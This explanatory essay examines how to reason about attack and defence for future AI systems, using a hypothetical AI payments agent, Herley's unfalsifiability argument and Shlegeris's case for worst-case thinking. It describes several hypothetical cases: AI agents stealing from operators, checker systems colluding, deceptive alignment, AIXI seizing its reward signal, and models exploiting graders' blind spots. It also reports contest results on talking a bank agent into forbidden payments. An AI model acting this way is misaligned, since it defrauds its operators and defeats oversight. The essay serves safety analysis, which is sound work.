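# How to discipline speculation about attack and defence in future AI systems

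## What attack and defence reasoning about future AI is

Attack and defence reasoning is a way of judging how safe a system is by imagining how someone would break it, what would stop them, and how they would get round that. Computer security engineers have long worked this way, and people who plan for advanced artificial intelligence have borrowed the method to argue about systems that do not exist yet. They ask, for instance, whether a company could keep control of an AI system more capable than its own staff, or whether today's safeguards would hold against criminals with much better tools. An engineer who thinks of an attack on a bank's website can usually get permission to try it, but someone who thinks of an attack on an AI system ten years off mostly cannot test it, so people tend to judge the argument by whether the story sounds plausible.

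An *adversary*, or attacker, is an agent that searches for ways to make a system fail and adapts to the defences it meets. Rust can make a bridge fail, but it is not an adversary because it does not look for the weakest bolt or move on to another after an inspection. The main definition in *adversary*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is narrower. It covers only persons, groups, organisations and governments, which excludes an AI system working against its owners. A looser definition in the same entry covers any entity that works to defeat the protections around information, which would include such a system.

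A *threat model* is a written statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can and cannot do, and what the defender is protecting. NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system. For AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as answering questions, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the attacker along four dimensions: position (an outsider, a legitimate user with limited rights, or someone who can tamper with a component upstream), knowledge of the system's internals, goal, and persistence (a single attempt or a long campaign).

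A *countermeasure* is anything a defender adds to a system to prevent an attack or limit its damage. NIST counts procedures as well as devices, so a lock and a rule that two people must sign each cheque both qualify. The *security mindset* is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, in addition to how it should work.

### People against AI, people with AI, and AI against its operators

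Talk of "AI attacks" runs together three situations with different adversaries.

Reasoning about attack and defence in future AI covers three kinds of case. In the first, people attack an AI system, for example by sending a company's AI agent a message that tricks it into doing something its owner forbids. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's official taxonomy of such attacks. In the second, people use an AI system to attack a target, which need not contain any AI. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), a press release for an international scientific assessment. In the third, the AI system works against the people who run it.

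*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The plan also covers mistakes, which involve no adversary, such as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Standard testing copes fairly well with mistakes because no adversary is looking for cases the tests missed.

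These kinds of adversary can overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that a person or another AI system could direct an attack through an AI agent, and that harmful behaviour can also arise without malicious orders, from instructions to be creative and make sure the task gets done. Such an agent has an insider's broad access and an outsider's capacity to act at scale, while traditional security frameworks tend to assume either many restricted users or a few trusted ones. It still helps to ask which adversary a speaker has in mind, because evidence about one does not easily transfer to another. For example, a long record of fraudsters fooling AI agents is weak evidence about whether an agent would steal on its own account.

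### From computer security to AI

The security technologist Bruce Schneier popularised the phrase "security mindset". *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (Schneier, 2008) begins with a toy ant farm that came with a card to post off for the ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could travel by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address a customer wrote down. In another example, a car dealership returned a serviced car to a customer who gave only a last name. A normal owner would enjoy the convenience, while someone with the security mindset would wonder who else could collect the car.

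Schneier separates noticing the vulnerability from deciding whether the dealership should tighten its security. That decision depends on the dealership's liability and insurance, which he treats as matters of "domain expertise". So even in his account, the mindset is a way to find possible attacks, and judging how much they matter takes another kind of knowledge.

*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, an early reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, went a little further, arguing that defenders should remove even oddities that look harmless, because a clever attacker can combine them. Its best-known case involves companies that sent email with a made-up return address at donotreply.com. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, including bank statements.

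Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the idea to AI. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* centres on an argument about a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. The program has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, only about one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad, and a program fed a billion random inputs a second would not receive one before the end of the universe. An adversary who understands the program may find one anyway. On this account, the damage comes from the search, and malice is incidental. A powerful AI system also searches, for whatever scores best by its own criterion, so it might land on rare and unwelcome outcomes too.

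The dialogue then separates an easier and a harder half of the skill, a distinction its admirers often miss. The easier half, which Yudkowsky calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each one. An ordinary paranoid hides the file of passwords, then encrypts it, then hides the key. The harder half is to stop relying on the assumption that nobody will read the file, by storing only a scrambled form of each password that is useless to a thief. The AI counterpart would be a system that pauses for approval whenever its abilities improve by more than a set amount, so that nobody's safety depends on guessing how fast it could improve. By this standard, people who trade long series of imagined attacks and defences are practising the lesser part of the tradition they claim to follow.

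Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page from an online encyclopedia with much material on AI alignment, turned these ideas into working rules. Readers should presume that any safety scheme, including their own next one, has a flaw until it survives sustained attack. They should also think from the adversary's position, whereas most people imagine the adversary looking at the defence and giving up. The page's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter pictured the programmers controlling the signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would score higher by seizing it.

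Arbital also describes a limit to the analogy with security. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose to have no thieves, the designers of an AI system can try to build one that does not want to defeat them, and the page treats this as the first line of defence. A commenter objected that the page gives no argument for likening AI design to facing an intelligent enemy. Whether AI training is adversarial also remains in dispute. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris says that a misaligned system may be adversarial but the training process is not.

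### An exchange about a payments agent

Suppose that, some years from now, an AI agent runs a company's payments. It registers suppliers, checks their invoices and releases the money. A critic claims that someone could divert money without anybody noticing.

Little of this is far-fetched. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, warns that an agent with these powers undoes decades of financial controls, because a single identity then does work that companies used to divide among several people. Agents already buy things in volume. One technical standard for payments by AI agents, x402, reported more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period.

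The argument might go like this.

1. A fraudster sends an invoice that imitates a regular supplier's, and the agent pays it. The company replies that the agent may pay only the accounts on an approved list.
2. The agent maintains the list, so a false supplier only has to get onto it. The company replies that an employee will approve every new supplier.
3. The employee relies on a summary that the agent writes, and if the agent itself is the thief, the summary will look fine. The company replies that a second AI system will check each payment against contracts and delivery records.
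4. The second system may have the same weaknesses as the first, or side with it. The company replies that outside auditors will compare the books with the bank's statements every month.
5. A month is long enough for money to disappear. The company replies that it will hold all large payments for several days, and the critic starts to talk about small ones.

Each step is reasonable enough on its own, but over the five rounds the adversary has changed from a fraudster with a forged invoice into the agent itself, and then into two AI systems acting together. The meaning of "without anybody noticing" has also changed, from *ever* to *within a month*. Nobody announced either change. The critic never named a set of controls that would settle the matter, and the company never named a loss it could accept or a test result that would make it take the agent out of service. The exchange will therefore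 stop when somebody gets bored or runs out of ideas, whether or not the agent is safe. And if the critic concludes that every control on the list is necessary, no observation could refute that.

The Arbital page includes a dialogue between a builder and a cryptographer. The builder has put a password-checking program in a fortress and proved mathematically that it answers only "Yep" or "Nope". The cryptographer replies that the time the program takes to answer "Nope" could give away part of the true password. The builder doubts that anyone could measure so small a difference over the internet. So far this resembles the payments argument, but the cryptographer then proposes trying a million passwords and comparing the delays statistically. That test would show whether the delays differ, and both of them could accept the answer.

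### Four claims that the exchange can produce

"Someone could divert money without anybody noticing" has at least four readings, and people who argue about it often hold different ones.

It may mean that **an attack exists**, that is, at least one course of action would get money past the controls. One working example proves this, but a failed search doesn't disprove it. In red teaming, people or programs look for such examples by attacking a real system so that its owners learn its weaknesses.

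*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a test close to the payments example. People competed for a $6,500 prize pool by trying to talk a simulated bank's AI agent into paying recipients outside its policy, and Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks against 14 AI models. On the three difficulty levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models alone made forbidden transfers in 140 of 76,842 trials, which shows that attacks on them can succeed. With a fixed, rule-based check between the model and the payment tool, the count was 0 of 69,297.

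Attacks could still succeed despite that zero. The trials came from 790 separate sessions by contestants. If each session had a chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing none in 790 would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁹⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* passes about 3/790. Uchibeke, whose company develops the check, therefore reports an upper bound of 0.38 per cent per session, in one simulated bank. The attacks were also replayed, so they could not adapt to the defence as a real adversary would. And the tally covers only payments to recipients off the list, so it would not include payments to a false supplier who had got onto it, as in the second round above.

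The company would like to establish the stronger claim that **no attack of a stated class exists**. Arbital explains the logical difficulty by comparing a bridge builder, who needs a design that stands up, with a security engineer, who needs a design against which *every* attack fails. Surviving all the attacks so far is only probabilistic evidence that a design meets that standard. Formal analysis can support the claim by proving mathematically that a model of a system withstands every attacker of a defined kind. A single counterexample within the class refutes the claim.

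Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, did this for x402 and three other standards, using the program Tamarin. Their attacker can intercept, alter, block and replay messages but cannot break the cryptography, and they assume that the AI agent may misuse its authority for any reason. A typical property is that a certain effect occurs only if a matching condition held earlier. For example, a service arrives only if someone had already paid for that same service. If the proof succeeds, the property holds for every sequence of events that the model allows. The proofs often failed. Of the 86 cases reported, 46 were known or calibration cases that they reproduced, and 40 were inconsistencies that nobody had documented. Even a successful proof would not cover an attacker who had stolen a key, because the analysis assumes that honest parties protect their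 long-term keys.

A finance director deciding whether to buy insurance needs a different kind of claim, that **an attack has a certain probability**, such as a 2 per cent chance of losing more than a million dollars in the first year. A single year, with or without a theft, would not show whether that figure is right. Scenario pricing supports this kind of claim by attaching probabilities and costs to imagined attacks. The contest data suggest why these probabilities are hard to estimate. Two of the 790 sessions produced half of the forbidden transfers, so the rate depended heavily on who took part.

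Finally, some steps in the exchange are claims that **people would respond in a certain way**. The third round assumes that an employee trusts the summary. Another story might assume that a manager ignores an alarm because the month's accounts are due. Inspecting the software can't test these assumptions. Wargames can help test them. These are structured exercises in which people make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis and see the consequences.

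Reasoning about attack and defence goes wrong when people treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. A critic who diverts money in a test has shown that an attack exists, but if the board concludes "we will probably lose money", it has added the probability itself. The company's engineers can make the reverse mistake by proving that no forged message will succeed and then telling the board that the payments are safe, when the proof doesn't rule out other attacks.

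Threat modelling is the practice of writing down who attacks, with what means and for what goal. It is most directly useful for the claim that no attack of a stated class exists, because the threat model defines the class, but it matters nearly as much for the other claims. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a threat model for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, lists four kinds of attacker, eleven places to attack, fourteen kinds of access and six goals. If the critic and the company had started from a list like that, someone would have had to say that the attacker had changed from the fraudster to the agent between the second and third rounds.

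## Why the list of defences grows and never shrinks

By the fifth round of the payments exchange, the company had accepted five controls. The critic had a reason for adding each one, but neither side had a reason for removing any, and it is hard to say what would count as one. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that this happens wherever people justify defences by calling them necessary. His argument needs only the premise that people can see a system fail but can never observe that it will not.

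### Herley's derivation

A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be false. A countermeasure is *necessary* if every system without it is insecure, and *sufficient* against an attack if it stops that attack by itself. Herley shows that claims of sufficiency are falsifiable and claims of necessity are not.

Let Y be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A system can be anything that protects something of value, such as a password or a company's payment controls. Herley does not define a bad outcome, and assumes only that people will recognise one when it happens. If a thief empties the company's account, its payment controls were not in Y, but a year without a theft does not show that they are in Y, because one could still happen later. Y covers the whole future, so nobody can ever observe that a system belongs to it.

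The claim that some measure X is necessary for Y means that every system in Y has X. Refuting it requires a system that lacks X but belongs to Y. Systems that lack X are easy to find, but nobody can observe that one belongs to Y, so nobody can refute the claim. This is true whatever X is. For example, a bank could declare that customers are secure only if they stand up while typing their passwords, and no observation would refute it.

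The claim that X is sufficient means that every system with X belongs to Y, so one theft from a system with X would refute it.

People easily mistake a sufficient defence for a necessary one because the same evidence seems to support both claims. If attackers keep guessing short passwords correctly, that supports the claim that a random password of more than 40 characters is sufficient to prevent guessing. It seems to support equally well the claim that a password that long is necessary. A correct guess at such a password would show that it isn't sufficient, but no observation would show that it isn't necessary.

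The result is a ratchet. When someone discovers an attack that the present defences do not stop, the defences were insufficient and the defenders add another. An attack that someone has merely imagined can have the same effect, since nobody can show that it will never happen. No discovery works in the other direction. In arguments about future AI systems, where people have to imagine most of the attacks and imagining one more costs almost nothing, the list can grow very fast. (Critics make a related complaint about arguments for AI catastrophe, which they call unfalsifiable.)

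Logical proof doesn't avoid this problem. Herley points out that any proof that X is necessary must start from premises that already state, in some form, what every secure system has. To prove that a password needs more than six characters, someone might assume that an attacker will try all the shorter ones. That assumption is also unfalsifiable, because it doesn't specify when the attacker will try them. Herley mentions having used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the assumption, because the attack could still come tomorrow.

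A single successful attack disproves an assumption about what attackers *cannot* do, such as solve the mathematical problem on which a cipher depends. But no observation disproves a mistaken assumption about what they *can* do, and people need assumptions of this second kind to conclude that a defence is necessary.

Defining security as meeting a list of goals, perhaps taken from a threat model, doesn't remove the difficulty. It is progress, because a company can check whether it meets the goals. But the company presumably cares about them because it wants to keep its money. A theft from a system that meets every goal would refute the claim that the goals are sufficient to protect the money, but the claim that they are necessary still can't be refuted. And if the company responds to the theft by adding a goal, it concedes that meeting the goals was never the real aim.

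### Measures that nobody can follow together

A list of defences that only grows leads to waste. Herley concludes that it can also become impossible to follow.

If several measures are all necessary for security, every secure system has all of them, so they must be compatible if any secure system exists. Measures that are each sufficient against a different danger may be incompatible. For example, keeping a painting in a bank vault protects it from burglars, and keeping it at home protects it from a fire at the bank, but the owner can't do both.

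Let Yᵢ be the set of systems safe from attack *i*, and Xᵢ the set of systems that have the measure against it. If every measure is necessary, each Xᵢ contains all of Yᵢ, so any system safe from all the attacks is in every Xᵢ. But if each Xᵢ is only a part of Yᵢ, there may be no system that is in every Xᵢ.

Herley's real case is passwords. Under standard advice, each password should be strong, random and used for only one account. In a set of slides, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley calculates how much someone with 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords would have to memorise. A 40-bit password is a random pick from 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about a trillion. The passwords alone come to 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits. The user must also remember which password goes with which account. There are 100! (100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1) ways to match them, which adds log₂(100!), or about 524 bits. The total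 is 4,524 random bits, which is about as hard to memorise as 1,361 digits of pi.

Never reusing a password is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from opening the user's account at another. People who treat the rule as necessary for all 100 accounts require something nobody can do, and they tend to assume it must be possible because they believe it is necessary.

The sum also depends on the common advice never to write passwords down. Someone who uses a password manager doesn't have to memorise their passwords, but a thief might get into the manager. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often each kind of theft happens. Anyone who regards all three rules as necessary will never consider whether the exchange is a good one.

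Claims of necessity also give people no way to rank the measures. Someone who cannot do everything can't tell from them whether changing passwords regularly matters more than not writing them down. Each piece of advice rests on its own assumptions about attackers, so people can only judge which assumptions sound more plausible. Herley cites a survey of 231 computer security experts, who differed greatly over how important various recommendations are for ordinary users.

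### What can happen and what will

Some engineers would reply that Y is the wrong target, because they call a system insecure if a bad outcome *can* happen, whether or not it ever will. Critics in exchanges like the payments one usually argue this way too. Let K be the set of systems for which bad outcomes cannot happen. Every system in K is also in Y, since an outcome that cannot happen never will. But a house with an unlocked window that no burglar ever tries is in Y and not in K.

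So a house that needs a window lock to be in K may not need one to be in Y. Nobody can observe whether a house is in K, either. A warning such as "without X, a theft can happen" has almost no content, because it means only that whatever X does not make impossible remains possible.

To conclude that an attack will happen because it can, people need a further assumption about attackers. Herley finds it in a popular textbook by Charles and Shari Pfleeger, who write that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". The usual justification is that many computer attacks cost almost nothing, so attackers have no reason not to try them all.

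Records of software flaws give a rough check on this. Most disclosed flaws get a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, by VulnCheck's figures.

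The 1.4 per cent figure comes from VulnCheck's own analysis, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). It compares the 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 with the number of flaws published in the same six months. Some of the 495 were older flaws, so the figure is not the share of newly published flaws that attackers went on to use. The ratio has fallen from 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023 and 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025, the latter figure from VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The number of newly exploited flaws still rose by 10 per cent on the previous half-year, while the number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent.

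Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows the count of published flaws beside the count of exploited ones. It doesn't calculate a ratio between them because the CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue CVE numbers, which raised the first count without affecting the second.

Other counts show a similar gap. Talos, a research unit of Cisco, found that published flaws rose by 105 per cent in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Microsoft's October release dealt with 1,415 flaws, only one of which attackers had exploited. But Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 they counted in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

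The rough size of the ratio matters more to Herley's argument than its exact value. If attackers used every means they could, the lists of exploited flaws would have to be missing about 98 of every 100 cases. The lists do miss some cases. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes five flaws in a medical records program that attackers began to exploit within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. VulnCheck saw this because it had put vulnerable copies of the program online as decoys. None of the program's flaws was on the US government's list.

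This doesn't show that defenders could safely have ignored the other 98 or 99 per cent, since many flaws presumably went unexploited because somebody fixed them in time. Garrity also warns that exploitation often comes months or years after publication. (VulnCheck sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that most of them can wait.) The record does refute claims with a deadline, such as "attackers will exploit every flaw within a month of publication". In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited only about 200 flaws that quickly, out of tens of thousands. No record could refute the claim that attackers will exploit every flaw *eventually*.

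### Claims that a test could refute

Whether the list can shrink depends on how people word their claims, and the simplest way to let it shrink is to add a deadline. Herley's proof holds only for claims with no time limit. "A company without X will suffer a theft within a year" is refuted as soon as one company goes a year without X and without a theft. Few defenders would make such a strong claim, though, because they would expect many companies without X to get through any given year by luck. They probably mean that X makes a theft less likely.

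Herley deals with that weaker claim as well. The natural test is to compare people who use a measure with people who do not. If the users suffer less fraud, the measure helps, and if they suffer more, it does harm. But suppose that there is no visible difference. A defender of the measure can always explain this away, and the explanations are often good ones:

- Passengers on ships with lifeboats fare no better than passengers on ships without them, until a ship sinks.
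- Attackers adapt, so they may leave a weakness alone while they have a cheaper way in. A thief who can guess passwords has no need to look over anyone's shoulder.
- The attack may be too rare to measure. If it strikes one user in a million each year, a comparison would need millions of users and several years.

If defenders accept every excuse for a measure that shows no benefit, "X improves security" is as unfalsifiable as "X is necessary". Herley's remedy is to state beforehand the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, lifeboats should save lives *when a ship sinks*. The general form is "if this condition holds and you don't do X, then this will follow", where both the condition and the outcome must be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because whenever the predicted harm fails to appear, someone can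 say that the attacker lacked motivation.

*Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) describes what can happen when nobody runs the test. In the late 1970s Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended that passwords include digits and special characters, assuming this would push people towards random-looking strings. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which Yudkowsky's dialogue presents as the deeper kind of security thinking. Scrambling also made it hard to see what passwords people were choosing. Organisations put great effort into making users comply with the rules, but for three decades hardly anyone checked the assumption behind them. When researchers finally did, they found that the rules did not have the predicted effect.

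Rules that force people to change their passwords regularly had a similar history. People believed regular changes were necessary for security because a new password would shut out a thief who knew the old one. An experiment by Yinqian Zhang and colleagues showed that many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. This refuted the reason for the belief, though not the belief itself.

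This makes Herley's conclusion look slightly too strong. If the stated reason for a measure predicts something, evidence can count against the measure. The list can therefore shrink, but it may take a very long time. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley said that mistakes about passwords were to be expected, but that taking decades to find them was avoidable. The interview's advice to managers is to describe what evidence would convince them that a policy is wrong, and to worry if they cannot.

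Herley and van Oorschot also criticise research that demonstrates new attacks. A demonstration does not show whether everyone should defend against the attack, or only some people, or some people in certain circumstances, and researchers often leave that question open. Readers are then likely to feel obliged to defend against it, though nobody has argued that they should. Herley and van Oorschot suggest that a realistic defender would try to minimise the sum of the risk and the cost of the defences, which allows for the possibility that a working defence is not worth having.

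Bruce Schneier took up the question of cost in a blog post, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), which replied to Herley's paper and called its argument "both true and not true". Schneier agreed that defences are easier to add than to remove, since it is easier to demand that all airline passengers take off their shoes than to argue that they needn't. But he pointed out that budgets are limited, and that analysts can estimate and compare the cost-effectiveness of different measures, even if this is "more of an art than a science". Herley agreed in the comments, but answered that progress would be hard as long as people could defend a measure with no measured benefit by appealing to a sufficiently motivated attacker.

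Another commenter on Schneier's post objected that some programming languages guarantee the absence of a class of flaws, so a defender who adopts one could retire older and costlier measures against the same flaws. Herley replied that proving a property is possible, but that nobody can falsify the claim that the property is *necessary*. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which was about replacing one sufficient measure with another. If the new measure stops every attack that people cite in favour of the old one, they no longer have that reason to keep it. They can still say that the old measure might stop some attack nobody has thought of, but they could say the same about any measure.

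Herley's reply usefully added that a mistaken belief that a property is necessary may do little harm if engineers only have to establish the property once, but does much more harm if two billion users have to act because of it.

### The payments agent again

In the payments exchange, the critic claims that all five controls are necessary, which is the kind of claim Herley describes. If the company ran for a year without the second AI system, which checks each payment, and lost nothing, that would not disprove the claim, because the critic would say that the thief was biding their time.

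The critic could also keep adding controls until they conflict. The company might bar all employees from seeing or changing suppliers' bank details, so that a dishonest one cannot redirect payments. It might also require an employee to check those details before every payment, in case the agent tries to redirect the money. Either rule would stop the thief it targets, but the company cannot follow both. It could instead ask the bank to confirm that each account belongs to the named supplier, which breaks the second rule but might stop both thieves.

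Herley's template gives the two sides a claim they could test. A critic who says that the payments are insecure without the second AI system could instead say, "If a forged invoice from a regular supplier reaches the agent, the company is more likely to pay it without the second system than with it." The company could then plant 200 forged invoices, send half of them through the second system, and count how many it pays from each half. It would not have to wait for a real attack to learn whether the second system helps. If it pays about as many from each half, the critic must either drop the second system or name another attack that it is there to stop. Two hundred invoices would reveal only a fairly large difference, so both sides should agree beforehand how small a benefit would still justify the expense. The test would not show how many real forgeries to expect.

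Uchibeke's contest data already have this form, because they compare models with and without a rule-based check. They are good evidence that the check improves outcomes against the contest's attacks, but no evidence that it is necessary, since another check might have worked as well.

The third round of the exchange is harder to treat in this way because the thief is the agent itself. The condition would have to be something like "if the agent intends to steal", which the company cannot easily arrange and might not recognise. The company could order a copy of the agent to steal and see which controls catch it, but a copy acting on orders may steal differently from an agent with purposes of its own. If the controls do catch the copy, the critic can still say that a *sufficiently capable* agent would have got away with it, and "sufficiently capable" can be stretched as easily as "sufficiently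 motivated".

The critic may be right about that. But to make the claim testable, the two sides would have to agree on limits to what the agent can do. For example, they might assume that it can write whatever it likes in its summaries but cannot alter the bank's own records. A single theft that involved altering those records would show that assumption to be false.

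## When a worst-case assumption is justified

The claim that a sufficiently capable agent would get away with theft rests on the worst-case assumption that, within stated limits, whatever can go wrong will. Herley's argument shows that something won't necessarily happen just because it can. There may still be good reasons to make the assumption, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, listed six in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He thought that people often confuse these reasons.

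How to answer someone who objects that a scenario is far-fetched depends on the reason for assuming the worst. Mary Phuong, who commented on the list of reasons, proposed a simpler division into two questions: when people should *believe* that things will go badly, and when they should *work on* such cases whether or not they expect them.

### Reasons to expect the worst

The most familiar reason to assume the worst case is that something is optimising against the defender. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking the proposed actions of an AI system that is trying to cause harm, and expects the system to find a harmful action that all ten miss. That action would be a strange one to pick at random, but the system is using a powerful search to find actions like it, so calling it far-fetched doesn't rule it out. An objector would have to show that nothing is searching for such actions,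 that they don't exist, or that they are too hard to find.

A bad outcome can also be likely because most of the possible outcomes are bad, even if nothing is seeking them out. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this argument about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training while having other goals. They thought that more training paths could lead to such a system than to a reliably safe one. The proper reply to the objection that such an outcome is far-fetched is to deny it and argue about what proportion of the possible outcomes are bad, because that proportion determines the risk. If half of the systems that training might produce are safe, the developer has an even chance of getting a safe one.

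Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, suggested adding the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to expect their own plans to go better than such plans usually do. Shlegeris gives no answer to it. A record of how similar projects turned out would be a suitable answer, and would also limit how pessimistic to be. If comparable projects usually take twice as long as planned, a company should double its estimate rather than assume the worst.

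### Reasons to work on the worst

The other three reasons don't require anyone to expect the bad case.

A researcher may assume the worst to find a general solution, as cryptographers do when they assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Some AI researchers likewise design safety methods as if they had no tools for inspecting a model's internals. They expect to have such tools but want methods that don't depend on them. When critics call the assumption far-fetched, these researchers agree, but add that a method that works in the bad case should also work in milder ones.

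Shlegeris says this answer holds only if nobody has yet shown that the assumption makes the problem impossible. This condition matters because no machine learning method beats guessing if future cases need not resemble past ones at all. And the payments company could refuse to pay anyone, which would guarantee that no thief ever gets its money.

Another reason is to put effort where it makes the most difference. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster, *p*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety research progresses. Its slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when *p* is 1 or 99 per cent. The same work therefore raises *p* about 25 times as much when the odds are even as when the outcome is nearly certain.

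On this reasoning, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent should work on situations worse than they expect, while accepting that those situations are unlikely. But someone who puts it at 90 per cent should work on situations better than they expect, so very pessimistic people can't use this reasoning to justify assuming the worst. The reasoning also leaves out what other researchers are doing. If most of them already work on the even-odds cases, another researcher may do more good elsewhere.

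Finally, many small risks can add up. Shlegeris doesn't expect a terrorist to join the team that labels an AI system's training data, but he can think of perhaps a hundred scenarios about as plausible, and he would like some people to work on preventing them. If someone objects that such a scenario is far-fetched, the answer is that it probably won't happen but is still worth preventing. Of the six reasons, this is the most likely to drive Herley's ratchet, because it justifies a defence against almost anything until somebody estimates the probabilities and costs.

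The critic in the payments exchange could have had any of these reasons for assuming that the agent would steal. If the critic expects the agent to look for ways to steal, the company can ask for evidence that it would. But if the critic only wants controls that work whatever the agent is like, evidence about this agent is irrelevant, and the company should ask what such controls would cost.

### How a search makes a rare disaster likely

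Suppose that a system can take any of a million actions, and that one of them is disastrous. A single random choice finds it with a probability of 0.000001. A million independent random choices find it with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent. The figure is less than 100 because random choices often repeat earlier ones. A search that goes through every action finds it for certain.

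The difference matters even more once the defenders improve their system. In a longer list of a hundred million actions, a hundred of them disastrous, the rate is still one in a million, and a million random choices have about a 63 per cent chance of hitting a disastrous one. If the defenders block 99 of the hundred, that chance falls to about 1 per cent, but an exhaustive search is still certain to find the one that remains. This is why Shlegeris says that removing some but not all of a hostile system's strategies achieves very little, whereas making bad outcomes rarer is real progress when only chance is at work.

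Most real attackers fall between guessing at random and trying everything, because they know something about where to look. If an attacker knows which thousandth of the original list contains the disastrous action, a thousand random tries within that part give the same 63 per cent chance of finding it as a million random tries across the whole list.

### Whether training is adversarial

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a misaligned AI system might search for ways round its overseers. They disagree about whether designers should treat the training process that produces the system as an opponent. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better.

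The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the security mindset is appropriate only if training has already produced a misaligned system. The laws that govern training do not "think back", as he puts it, meaning that they do not work to get a bad model past anybody. Shlegeris agrees that if a few of the models training could produce would be dangerous, the risk depends on how common those models are. Pope also argues that models have become much better at working out what their designers meant. In a study of RoBERTa, an early language model, for example, more training on general text moved the model from relying on shortcuts in a small set of examples towards learning the intended linguistic rule.

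In an older reply, one program proposes plans and another grades them. If the planner is powerful and the grader has blind spots, the planner will eventually propose a terrible plan that gets a high grade. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay defending the security mindset, admits that modern AI systems don't work like this and offers a better argument. Designers always rely on security assumptions, such as that the training data cannot teach a system to deceive them. No amount of intelligence can break a true assumption, but if one is false, a sufficiently good learner may discover that, or something that follows from it, and the designers would then be safer with a worse learner. On this view, a situation is adversarial whenever designers have reason to wish their own system were less capable, even if nobody means any harm.

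Suppose a company trains an AI system to write code and deducts marks for security flaws. If the system writes a program with a flaw that the graders can't see, they will give it full marks, which teaches it to write flaws they can't see.

The essay also cites an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly bred insects from the groups with the fewest adults. Some groups ate more of one another's eggs and larvae, which is the response described in the popular version of the story. But others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs, and laying fewer eggs is roughly the restraint an optimist would have hoped for. The experiment shows that selection can reach its target in ways nobody chose, but not that those ways are usually unwelcome. Pope and Shlegeris care about how often they are.

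A commenter objected that false assumptions can cause disasters in systems that don't learn, such as nuclear reactors, and that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. The second objection is more serious because training rewards high scores, and a model has no reason to use a grader's blind spot unless it gains something from it.

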